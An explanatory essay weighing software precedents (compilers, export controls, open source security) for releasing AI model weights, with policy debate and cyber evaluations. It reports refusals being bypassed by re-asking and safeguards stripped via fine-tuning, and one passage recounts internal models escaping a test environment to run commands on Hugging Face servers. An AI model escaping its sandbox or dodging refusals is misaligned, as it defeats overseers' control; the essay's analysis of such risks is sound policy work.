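# Compilers, encryption, hacking tools and vulnerability disclosure as precedents for releasing AI model weights

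## What releasing model weights means, and how to test a comparison

Releasing an AI model's weights means publishing the very long list of numbers it uses to compute an output from an input, such as a typed question. During training, the developer runs the model on huge numbers of examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs suit the developer's purpose. Anyone with the finished weights and enough computing power can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not its training data and code are public. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers, and people use it over the internet.

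People disagree about whether developers should publish the weights of very capable AI models, and every side draws on precedents from older software. They cite compilers and open source programs, encryption under export control, hacking tools made for security testers, and the practice of publishing software flaws. The harms and benefits in those cases have had decades to become clear, while capable open-weight models have existed for only a few years.

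### What a download allows

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) wrote *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) for the president after a public consultation. The report describes in detail what changes when model weights are released.

People who have the weights can alter the model. They can fine-tune it by training it further on new examples, perhaps to teach it a language its developer neglected. They can also compress it or merge it with other models. All this takes much less money and skill than training a model from scratch. The same methods can remove safeguards, the refusals and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Once one person has removed them, that person can share the altered copy with everyone else.

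The developer also can no longer see what users do with the model, because it runs on machines that the users own or rent. This appeals to hospitals and banks, which can use the model without sending patient or customer data to the developer, but it makes misuse harder to detect.

A developer cannot take a model back after releasing its weights. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, can delete a file, but people who have already downloaded it can keep copying it. The French company Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.

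Hosted models have weak safeguards too, and NTIA acknowledges that users "jailbreak" them with cleverly worded requests. But a provider that notices a jailbreak can adjust its filters, ban the account or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists monitoring, automatic filters and user bans among the measures that nobody can apply to every copy of a released model. A released model keeps its trained refusals, but people with access to the weights can often undo them easily. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, AISI's testers got past the refusals just by asking again.

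A government could make a very large open model harder to use, though it could not recall the copies. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights, is a 1.56-terabyte download, and few people can run a model that size at home. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison recorded the download size on the day of the model's release and counted seven companies already offering it as a service (Willison (2026), *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). NTIA observed that large or heavily used models tend to depend on commercial data centres, where legal demands can have some effect.

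"Open weight" does not mean "open source". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires. Kimi K3's licence also obliges large companies that sell access to models to make a separate agreement with the model's developer.

### The dispute of July 2026

In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration was debating how to respond to Chinese open-weight models, which were improving fast and winning American users. On 24 July Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, the Linux Foundation and 21 other organisations published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories began by recalling that in the 1980s the pioneers of open source software challenged the belief that software would advance only under tight corporate control. They wrote that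 the software this movement produced now supports most of the internet and much of the US government's work, and argued that the United States faces a similar choice over AI.

The signatories argued that open weights let small firms and universities build on advanced models without paying for training, create competition among suppliers, and free customers from dependence on one company. They conceded that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they replied that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable strength. They added that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that transparency has served software security better than obscurity. They wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

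The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* explained companies' positions by their business models: a chip maker such as Nvidia gains from every additional model, while companies that sell access to closed models stand to lose. This explanation fits Nvidia well but fits OpenAI and Google less well, since both signed despite selling mostly closed models.

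Anthropic, which also sells closed models, did not sign. It replied on 27 July, the day the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that the company had ever sought a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wrote that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about misuse, because the people who misuse models are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked for tighter controls on chips for China, action against the industrial-scale copying of American models through their outputs, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

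Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including most of its economics, but disputed its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thought the opposite was at least as likely, worried mainly about biology, and wanted to settle the question case by case through testing.

The two positions are closer than the quarrel suggested. Neither side wanted a ban, both accepted that release is irreversible, and the signatories also favoured rigorous evaluation. They disagree about timing. If protections depend on demonstrated harm, they come too late for anyone to withdraw the weights, but tests before release may fail a model over harm that would never have occurred. Amodei also left open the hardest case, in which a model fails the test and no mitigation works. A testing rule with any force would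 then bar that model's release. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* called the statement ambiguous because the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Mozilla's chief technology officer wrote that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In the newest measurement, from 3 December 2026, Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on an index that combines many tests and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first matched it. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so it is smallest at a release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out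 on 4 November.

Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its general index. In the spring, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and concluded that the gap is almost twice as long as the public tests show.

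Open-weight models trail closed models by around half a year in hacking, the ability that matters most to several of the software precedents. Barry reached that figure in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (October 2026) for GLM-5.3, then the strongest open model on Epoch AI's cyber index. UK AISI had found a lag of four to seven months in the summer, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American closed models reached between 28 and 29.

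AISI treats the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities circulate without safeguards. Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the gap between the best existing models and those anyone can download is larger than these figures show. If a closed model of the same strength has already been on sale for three months, releasing an open one adds little new ability, but it lets people use that ability without a provider monitoring them.

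### Marginal risk

"What a release adds" has a name in this debate, marginal risk. It is a difference between two expected harms, given what attackers already have:

marginal risk = (expected harm if the developer releases) − (expected harm if the developer does not)

To illustrate the subtraction with invented numbers, suppose that 20 criminal groups a year try to break into hospitals, each has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding, and each success costs $10 million.

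| Invented case | Groups | Chance of success | Expected yearly harm | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 20 | 5% | $10m | – |
| Release; only attackers use the model | 30 | 8% | $24m | +$14m |
| Release; hospitals use it too, to find and close holes | 30 | 3% | $9m | −$1m |

In the second row, a critic who blamed the release for all $24 million of harm would overstate its effect, since $10 million would have happened without it. In the third row, more groups attack, but the hospitals are still safer than before. If the release also raised the yearly probability of a $100 billion disaster from one in 100,000 to three in 100,000, the expected harm would rise by $2 million, and the marginal risk in the third row would go from minus $1 million to plus $1 million. Whether the release increases or reduces risk in this example therefore depends on probabilities too small for anyone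 to observe.

The subtraction also depends on the choice of baseline. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater for open models than for closed ones, greater than for other technologies such as search engines, and greater than the risk from weights already in circulation. Suppose the $14 million in the second row comes from ten developers, each releasing a model slightly stronger than the last and adding $1.4 million. Under the last condition, each could truthfully call the marginal risk of its own release small. NTIA partly recognized this problem, warning that the existence of unsafe open models does not make it wise to distribute another. A developer forecasting the effect of one release has reason to take rivals' models as given, but a government writing a rule for all developers does not, because its rule would cover the rivals' releases too.

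NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence was not enough to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It also noted that researchers mostly study models that have already been released, so even with more research of this kind, proof that a release was dangerous may come only afterward.

### Who gains from published knowledge

Estimating either term of the subtraction requires an account of who gains from a release and why. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) gave one for the publication of AI research in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, and it carries over well to weights. They started from a dispute over GPT-2, an early language model. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the larger versions' weights because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake text, and it called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure". The phrase comes from computer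 security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker before telling the public.

OpenAI's critics drew on the same field. A University of Washington team built Grover, a fake news generator, and defended publishing it by arguing that malicious actors could easily build their own and that defenders needed to understand the attack. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, cited security research when his team released a language model in full. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two students who had reproduced GPT-2, contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so that is common before software flaws are disclosed. Shevlane and Dafoe objected that these arguments took conclusions as well as vocabulary from the field, and that those conclusions were based on facts about software.

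Shevlane and Dafoe's framework considers how publication affects both attackers and defenders. Attackers gain little from published knowledge if they could have discovered it themselves or got it from one another. They also gain little if they cannot use it. Their ability to use it depends on whether they notice and understand the publication, how much more skill and money an attack requires, and how easily they can turn defensive knowledge to offence, for example by studying a detector to evade it. The attackers who gain most are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to have found it themselves. Who falls in this zone depends on what is published. Working attack code extends it to novices, while model weights matter most to people who could not have paid for the training.

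Researchers often defend publishing by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe set that excuse aside and ask each researcher which decision they would want the whole field to adopt, which is also a reply to the ten developers in the example above.

In this account, how much disclosure helps defenders also depends first on whether they already had the knowledge and whether they can use it. It then depends on how many more people will look for a solution once the problem is public, and on whether a solution exists at all or the weakness is part of the system's foundations. It also matters whether defenders can detect the attack and whether detecting it helps. If there is a solution, one party may be able to impose it centrally, or millions of people may each have to do something. The more severe the possible harm, the larger the overall effect of disclosure,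 whether it helps or hurts.

Software flaws do well on these tests. Programmers can often write a patch in weeks, the patch removes the flaw, and automatic updates carry it to users. Attackers might well have found the flaw on their own. Locks do worse because they are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing each lock. Some viruses have no vaccine, and a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb without helping its neighbour defend itself.

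Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI was more like locks than software. AI systems imitate people, so misuse tends to exploit social habits, which nobody can patch. For example, criminals committed fraud by faking the voice of a company's chief executive over the telephone. Recognising people by voice is a useful and deeply ingrained habit. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that detection would solve the problem, because attackers can run their output through the detector and use only what it misses. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does.

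Part of this argument is out of date, because models can now attack software as well as people. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. A patch can remove a software flaw, so the reasoning borrowed from computer security may be right for these attacks, depending on whether defenders patch faster than attackers exploit. In biology, the doubt about that reasoning still fully applies. Shevlane and Dafoe expected this kind of variation within AI, so their framework holds up better than their overall verdict on the field. They acknowledged that the framework covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the economic and scientific benefits of publishing, which could outweigh a loss of security. It also doesn't address most of the July letter's claims about competition and access.

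### Five questions for a precedent

The framework has too many parts to apply to every case in turn. Five questions keep most of its force:

1. **How much of an attack does the released thing perform?** A textbook leaves nearly all the work to the reader, and a finished exploit leaves very little. The less skill an attacker must add, the further the Goldilocks zone reaches towards novices.
2. **Would attackers have had it anyway?** They might have built it, bought it, stolen it or used an equivalent. The answer can differ between a state's hackers and a teenager, and the whole population of attackers counts, including those a long way below the most capable.
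3. **Can defenders fix the weakness, and how fast?** A fix that exists only in principle protects nobody. What counts is the time until the people at risk have it in place.
4. **Can anyone see or stop misuse after release?** Providers of hosted software can watch it and switch it off. With a downloaded file, someone else has to do the detecting, usually the victim or the police.
5. **How large is the worst harm?** A society can absorb a run of moderate losses while it learns from them. It cannot learn its way out of a single loss that is large enough.

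Only the second question is directly about the baseline for marginal risk. The others are about how far a release moves the result from that baseline, and in which direction.

### When a precedent counts as evidence

Answering the questions for an old case is useful only if we can learn something about weights from old cases. Scholars have debated the same issue at length for the comparison between AI and nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such work say that the two technologies differ too much, because bombs are a narrow class of weapon, while AI is general-purpose software that private companies develop and inspectors can hardly see.

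Hatz replies that many uses of an analogy do not require close similarity. Terms from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence, can help people state exactly how AI differs. Nuclear failures can also serve as warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and proposals for AI could fail for the same reason. The boldness of early nuclear diplomacy also makes ambitious ideas respectable. But copying a policy from one field to the other does require close similarity, and the critics have a point there.

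The July letter makes the demanding kind of comparison. Its signatories inferred from the success of open source software that open weights would also succeed, and that governments should treat them accordingly. This inference holds only if whatever made open source software succeed also applies to weights.

This standard is stricter than a list of resemblances, but differences that had no part in causing the old outcome do not count against a comparison. For example, people can read source code, but nobody can read weights in that way. This difference is serious if open source software became secure because many people read it, but matters much less if it became secure because many people ran it, broke it and reported what broke. A comparison that looks sound can also fail because a cause of the old outcome is missing from the new case. One proposal in Hatz's review would govern AI chips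 as governments have governed uranium, by controlling a scarce physical input. But a person who downloads a trained model does not need the chips that trained it, and the proposal's proponents acknowledged that released weights have no direct nuclear counterpart and could undermine the scheme.

A single precedent is weak evidence, even if it is well matched. Nobody knows what would have happened had the information stayed secret, and the surviving record may be biased. Several precedents are more useful, especially if they turned out differently. If releases went well where fixes spread quickly and badly where they did not, the speed of the fix is a plausible cause, and the next question is how quickly fixes spread after a model's weights are released.

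## Compilers and the argument from general-purpose tools

Programmers write software in languages that people can read, such as C, but a processor can run only machine code, which consists of numbers that stand for very simple operations. A compiler is a program that translates the programmer's text into machine code. It treats a hospital's appointment system and a program that locks the hospital's files for ransom in the same way. Much of the code in the two may be identical, since both open files, encrypt data and send messages over a network.

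Criminals compile malware with ordinary compilers, yet hardly anyone thinks compiler makers should be held responsible. Compilers are therefore the clearest example for the argument that society should treat model weights as it treats other general-purpose tools, by leaving the tools alone and punishing the people who misuse them. The best-known proponents of this argument use other examples, such as pens, web browsers and electric motors. Compilers suit the argument better because they are software, anyone can copy them for free, and malware authors rely on them.

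### Blaming the user, not the toolmaker

The AI researcher and entrepreneur Jeremy Howard gave the fullest version of the argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to a white paper that proposed enforceable safety standards for the most capable models. He started from the premise that a model is a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen, and that nobody can guarantee such a device will never cause harm. A developer who had to give that guarantee could do so only by keeping the weights and selling a restricted service. Howard preferred the law's existing approach, which punishes the person who does the harm, while "the tool-maker doesn't get in trouble". He argued that a model only calculates numbers, and that harm becomes possible when somebody connects it to a system that acts on them. He therefore wanted the law to govern uses, with stricter rules for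 dangerous ones such as medicine and a duty to disclose when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

Howard also argued that restricting access would be worse. If only a few companies had full access to the strongest models, everyone who wanted power or money would try to steal the weights, train their own models or get a job with access to them. Unscrupulous people would often succeed, while the honest majority would have only the restricted service.

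In *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), the AI researcher Andrew Ng used the electric motor to argue against holding toolmakers liable for misuse. The same motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If motor makers were liable for every harmful use, Ng expected them to close down or make motors too small to be useful. That might prevent some guided bombs, but society would also lose blenders and dialysis machines. An inspector also cannot tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor.

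Unlike a motor, a model can refuse requests, but it may be unable to tell which ones are harmful. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Ng cites, argue in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that a would-be bioterrorist would mostly ask about ordinary synthetic biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be certain of never helping. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Whether the answer is harmful depends on who is asking and why. A compiler built to reject malware would have the same problem with a routine that encrypts files.

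### The California bill

Howard and Ng both used this argument against SB 1047, a bill that California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, a submission to the bill's drafters, Howard (2024) compared a model to a word processor, a calculator and a web browser, and warned that liability would leave such tools to big businesses with well-funded legal teams.

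The bill was narrower than these comparisons suggest. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, it covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. It required developers to assess risks and be able to shut down models they controlled, but not copies others had downloaded.

As introduced, the bill barred public release if an "unreasonable risk" remained that someone could use a model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It did not require a model to be harmless. A capability was hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without such a model. This is close to a test of marginal risk, and compilers, pens and motors would pass it easily. A commenter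 on the LessWrong post *My takes on SB 1047* went further and read the bill as almost requiring the model itself to do new intellectual work that the harm depended on.

Howard's better objection concerned liability for fine-tuned models. In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), he described a version of the Chinese model Qwen 2 that other developers had fine-tuned using about 0.03 per cent of the original training time. The original called Taiwan an inseparable part of China, and the altered version called it a sovereign state. Wiener had proposed to free the first developer of liability only if the fine-tuning used more than 25 per cent of the original computation. The first developer would therefore have been liable for behaviour that others had added with little computation. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, which mainly criticised false claims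 by the bill's opponents, also counted this among the bill's real defects, because under the May version a developer could keep altering someone else's model without ever taking over the liability.

Motors and compilers do not raise this problem to the same degree, and it complicates the case both for and against releasing weights. It seems unfair to blame a developer for what others do to a model after release. But if a stranger can change a model's behaviour that cheaply, safeguards built into the weights offer little protection, and the decision to release is the developer's last chance to prevent misuse.

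Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. SB 53, a successor bill, imposed a lighter duty, according to the committee's later analysis. It required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, but did not require them to keep that ability.

### How compilers turned out

Restricting compilers would do very little against malware. Several excellent ones are free and open source, and a competent programmer can write a simple one. Anyone able to write serious malware can easily get a compiler, so publishing another adds almost no risk.

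Governments once controlled one kind of compiler, though for a different reason. *Category 4*, the computer section of the US export control list, in September 2008 included compilers "specially designed" for "multi-data-stream processing" equipment, meaning parallel computers that process many streams of data at once. The item covered only source code, the form that programmers can read and change. The stated reasons for control were national security and anti-terrorism. The United States uses its national-security entries to carry out the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries on arms and technology with both civilian and military uses, so the compiler item very probably had a counterpart on the Wassenaar list.

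The item was later removed. By the time the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2009 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2010) deleted the whole entry, its description mentioned only information-security software.

Base's *ECCN 4E993*, a guide to the US list, explains that governments control powerful computers because they could be used in nuclear weapons design, advanced simulation and signals intelligence. The list probably also included compilers made for these computers because they help owners get full use of the machines. Nothing in the list suggests that malware was a reason.

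This small episode counts against the strongest form of the toolmaker's argument. Howard had named computers among the technologies that the law does not reserve for big companies. Anyone may build one, but in 2008 an American exporter needed a licence or a licence exception to send a computer above a certain speed to many countries. Regulators raised such limits as ordinary machines improved. They were willing to control a general-purpose tool while it was much faster than what everyone already had, and stopped controlling it as it became common.

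Defenders have gained a great deal from compilers, which can add protections to every program they translate. One common protection places a secret value in memory next to the address that tells the processor where to continue after finishing a task. An attacker who overwrites the address usually destroys the secret value as well, so the program stops before following the attacker's instructions.

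Compilers also help programmers find flaws before release. AddressSanitizer, a tool that Google engineers built into widely used compilers, adds a check to each use of memory, so that a program halts and prints a report when it reads or writes where it should not. Without the check, many such errors go unnoticed until an attacker finds them. By 2012 the tool had found more than 300 previously unknown bugs in the Chromium browser. AddressSanitizer works especially well with fuzzing, which runs a program on enormous numbers of odd or damaged inputs to see what breaks. Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes open source projects, and by 2023 it had helped them find and fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

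Attackers can fuzz too, but a program's maintainers can run these tools on every new version and ship the fixes in their normal updates. Compilers are about as favourable a precedent for open release as there could be, because releasing them let defenders protect many programs with little effort while giving attackers almost nothing they lacked.

### Dividing an intrusion into steps

Compilers gave attackers so little because they do only one of the four steps in an intrusion, translating an exploit into machine code. Before that, someone has to find a flaw and write the exploit. Afterward, someone has to operate the intrusion, which means choosing a target, getting in, moving from one computer to the next, and taking or destroying something without being stopped.

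Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, illustrate the early steps with an old flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites. One of its functions handled errors badly and could write outside the memory set aside for it. Explaining the flaw helps whoever has to repair it. A proof of concept, an input that makes PHP crash, confirms that the flaw is real but gives an attacker little else. A published exploit for the same flaw gives its user remote control of the server.

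A compiler only translates the attacker's code, and the attacker has to do the rest of the work. Many exploits do not need even the translation, because they are written in languages that run without a separate compiling step. A compiler with AddressSanitizer also helps to find flaws, but somebody has to supply the inputs and work out what a crash means.

| Step | What a compiler does | What open-weight models did in 2026 tests |
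|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Adds checks that expose some errors | Found and explained many known flaws in source code |
| Writing the exploit | Nothing | Wrote working exploits for many known flaws |
| Translating it | All of it | Models can run an ordinary compiler |
| Operating the intrusion | Nothing | Kimi K3 completed one simulated attack in ten, against no active defenders |

The first two rows of the last column come from Saebo and colleagues, who gave ten models 430 tasks built on existing vulnerabilities. For each task, a model had to find and explain a flaw, produce a proof of concept, and then write an exploit. Security experts rated how close each proof of concept came to a usable attack. The researchers classed the analysis and weaker proofs of concept as safe to provide, and stronger proofs of concept and all exploits as risky. They typically checked that an answer worked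 on the vulnerable program but not on a repaired one.

The open-weight models in the test (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, MiMo V2.6 Pro and GLM 5.3) succeeded on 62 to 68 per cent of the safe tasks and 59 to 64 per cent of the risky ones. None refused more than ten of its 1,290 requests. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused 28 to 62 per cent of the safe ones, which supports the complaint that hosted safeguards hinder defenders.

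Of the closed models' refusals, 99.5 per cent came from the provider's filters or from the provider switching the user to another model, rather than from the model itself. Releasing a model's weights lets people run it without these protections, whereas compiler makers never had any such protections to lose.

In a further experiment, the DeepSeek model wrote working exploits for 15 of 27 flaws without help, and for 26 when the researchers also gave it a proof of concept of the most dangerous grade. The unaided result matters most for the comparison with compilers, because a person who knew only that a flaw existed could have obtained a working exploit for more than half of these flaws.

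The tests used known flaws, and the models received a description of the flaw for the second and third parts. They worked on isolated targets with no internet access and did not have to carry out an intrusion. There is less evidence on operation. For open-weight models, the table has only one complete run, by Kimi K3 in the UK and US government institutes' test. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's internal models went further in July 2026. During a security test, they chained together several previously unknown flaws, escaped from the test environment and ran commands on Hugging Face's production servers. Those models were closed and unreleased, so the incident does not show that a model anyone can download could do the same.

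Some programmers think of language models as compilers. The security blog Shostack + Friends considers the idea in a discussion of writing code, where a person describes in English what a function should do and the model produces the code. Applied to hacking, the comparison works against the argument from neutral tools, because a model can sometimes start from a request for an attack, while a conventional compiler needs the complete attack written in a programming language. The compiler's good record depended on how much skill its user had to supply, and open-weight models already supply a good part of that skill.

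Joshua Saxe, who has had a long career in computer security, argues in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that attackers could already break into most networks when they chose to, so a larger supply of unknown flaws gives them little extra. If a lack of flaws and exploits had been holding attackers back, breaches should have surged by the time Saxe wrote, and Saxe saw no surge. This is a serious point about capable attackers, but it applies less to people who previously could not write an exploit at all. A few months of increased breaches could also overturn the evidence for it.

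### Benign uses and liability for users

Advocates of open release can accept all this and still reply that most people use models for harmless purposes, and Ng was surely right that good uses far outnumber bad ones. That is a strong reason not to ban models in general, and it may be enough for everyday abuses such as spam, where the losses are limited and the benefits large. But counting uses gives a request for homework help the same weight as a request for an exploit, and an attacker can use one exploit against thousands of organisations. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* makes this point about reuse and adds that defenders have to cover every weakness. A rare bad user's own ability limits the harm they can do with a compiler, but with models that limit rises with each release.

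The other reply is that the law can still punish the users. This works well when the user is a known organisation with something to lose. A hospital that relies on a model for diagnosis, or a bank that uses one to refuse loans, has assets, records and a regulator, and it decides how to use the model's output. Dries Buytaert, founder of the web publishing software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that each party should answer for the decisions it controls. Drupal's developers are responsible for how they handle security flaws in the software, but not for a fraudulent site that someone runs on it. Likewise, a company that builds an AI agent decides whether the agent can delete a database without a person's approval, and should answer for that decision.

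Companies that run models for others can also do some of the policing. Stout wants the law to focus on them because they see accounts, payments and patterns of use, and can often stop abuse more cheaply than anyone else. Stout is mainly thinking of closed providers, but the argument also applies to companies that sell access to large open models such as Kimi K3.

User liability is weakest against the people critics worry about most. A ransomware gang in a country that will not extradite its members has little to fear from a lawsuit in California, and if it runs its own copy of a model, no provider monitors how it uses it. Howard acknowledged that developers could always remove the safeguards from open source software, and that regulation of this kind can only define what is legal, not control what people do. The law has never had much control over how such gangs use compilers either, but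 that did little harm because compilers added so little to what the gangs could do.

Like the protections that *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* calls for, liability comes after the harm. It can work for losses that a court can measure and a defendant can pay for, but no defendant could compensate the victims of an engineered epidemic.

Some people would therefore put part of the burden back on the developer. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI proposed strict liability, under which developers of the most advanced systems would pay for the harm their systems cause even if they had not been careless. That would give them a reason to look for dangers that no regulator had listed. It would also be a heavy burden on developers who publish weights, because they cannot supervise the copies or control how others modify them. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should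 Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) takes the milder position that governments should not ban open models, but developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level whether or not they release the weights.

Even some critics of SB 1047 treated the toolmaker's exemption as conditional. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, did not think in 2024 that open models were too dangerous to release. But he granted in *SB 1047 is Amended* that if they became too dangerous and a large company released one anyway, a law like SB 1047 would be among the gentlest remedies. In an exchange on the newsletter Understanding AI, a reader suggested that regulating finished systems was enough if AI would only ever be as dangerous as computer chips, but that AI as dangerous as nuclear weapons would require controls on its components. An opponent of the bill agreed that this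 was the argument, and said that something much stronger than SB 1047 would probably be right for AI that dangerous.

Buytaert would let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence both that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model made catastrophe that much easier, but he believed it was "just a matter of time".

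## Open source code, compiled code and what outsiders can inspect

Some advocates of open release argue that publishing a tool makes it safer. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* says that open weights let a broad community examine how a model behaves, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, much as outsiders had done for open source software. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had already claimed in 2024 that open models could be safer than closed ones. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) connects this claim to a saying among open source programmers that "many eyes make all bugs shallow".

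The saying assumes that outsiders can find and fix flaws. Whether they can do so depends on the form in which they receive the software.

### Source code and compiled code

A programmer who wants a website to admit only adults might write `if (age >= 18)` in source code. Another programmer can see what the line does and change the limit to 21. A compiler may turn the line into the five bytes 83 F8 11 7E 0A, which make the processor compare a number with 17 and jump ahead ten bytes if the number is 17 or less. The program still works, but the word "age" is gone, along with any comment explaining the limit.

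Specialists can recover much of a compiled program's logic, but the work is slow, and they must redo any fixes when the maker issues a new version. Companies that want to keep their methods secret therefore often distribute only compiled code. The distinction between source code and compiled code has also mattered in legal disputes over American controls on exporting encryption.

Nobel and colleagues describe two practices that source code makes possible, pull requests and forks. In a pull request, an outsider proposes a change and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. Intel and AMD regularly contribute code to Linux this way so that the open source operating system runs well on their chips. A fork is a separate version that outsiders develop independently. Apple built Darwin, the core of its Mac and iPhone systems, partly on open source code from Berkeley.

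### How long flaws stayed hidden

*Security of Open Source and Closed Source Software* (Schryen, 2009), which examined the published vulnerabilities of 17 open and closed source packages, does not show that openness makes software much more secure. The average time between disclosures was shorter for open source in half of the cases and no different in the others. The vulnerabilities were about equally severe in both groups.

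More frequent disclosures could mean that open programs had more flaws or that more people were finding them. The makers of closed software can also fix a flaw without telling anyone, which keeps it out of the count. Schryen's figures do not support a large security advantage for either open or closed software.

The best-known failure of the "many eyes" idea is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free library that a large share of websites used to encrypt their connections. To check that a connection was still alive, a computer could send the server a short message and state its length, and the server would send the message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive the byte plus whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the server's private encryption key.

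The version of OpenSSL that introduced the Heartbleed flaw came out in March 2012, and the public learned of the flaw in April 2014. Anyone could have read the code in that time, but few qualified people did. The project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Neel Mehta of Google and engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found the flaw independently. Mehta was auditing the source code line by line, while the Codenomicon engineers were improving a product that tests programs from the outside and did not need to read the code. The repair took only a few lines of code.

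The xz backdoor of 2024 was deliberate. xz is a file-compression package that most versions of Linux include. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years making useful contributions to it and became one of its maintainers. According to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024), the releases of late February and 9 March contained malicious code, most of it in compressed files that looked like test data. Another part was only in the packages that users downloaded, so someone reading the public repository would have noticed nothing wrong.

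Freund (2024), a Microsoft engineer, discovered the xz backdoor without looking for one. On a test version of Debian Linux, remote logins were using a lot of processor time, and a tool that checks programs' use of memory was reporting errors. He traced both problems to xz and published the finding in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* on 29 March, about five weeks after the first release containing the backdoor. Most stable versions of Linux had not yet adopted the affected releases. In a reply on the mailing list, Delalande (2024) asked for extra scrutiny of recent Linux kernel changes involving the person behind those releases, which others could check because the kernel work was also public.

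Openness let Jia Tan join the project and also let Freund trace a half-second delay to its cause. Closed software has had similar intrusions. In spring 2020 attackers hid a backdoor in updates to Orion, a network-management product from SolarWinds, and the public did not learn of it until December.

In both open source cases, people detected a flaw by running the software, though Mehta also found Heartbleed by reading the source code. This supports the case for open weights, because anyone can run a downloaded model and report what goes wrong. But people still had to read the code afterwards to learn what had caused the fault and what to change.

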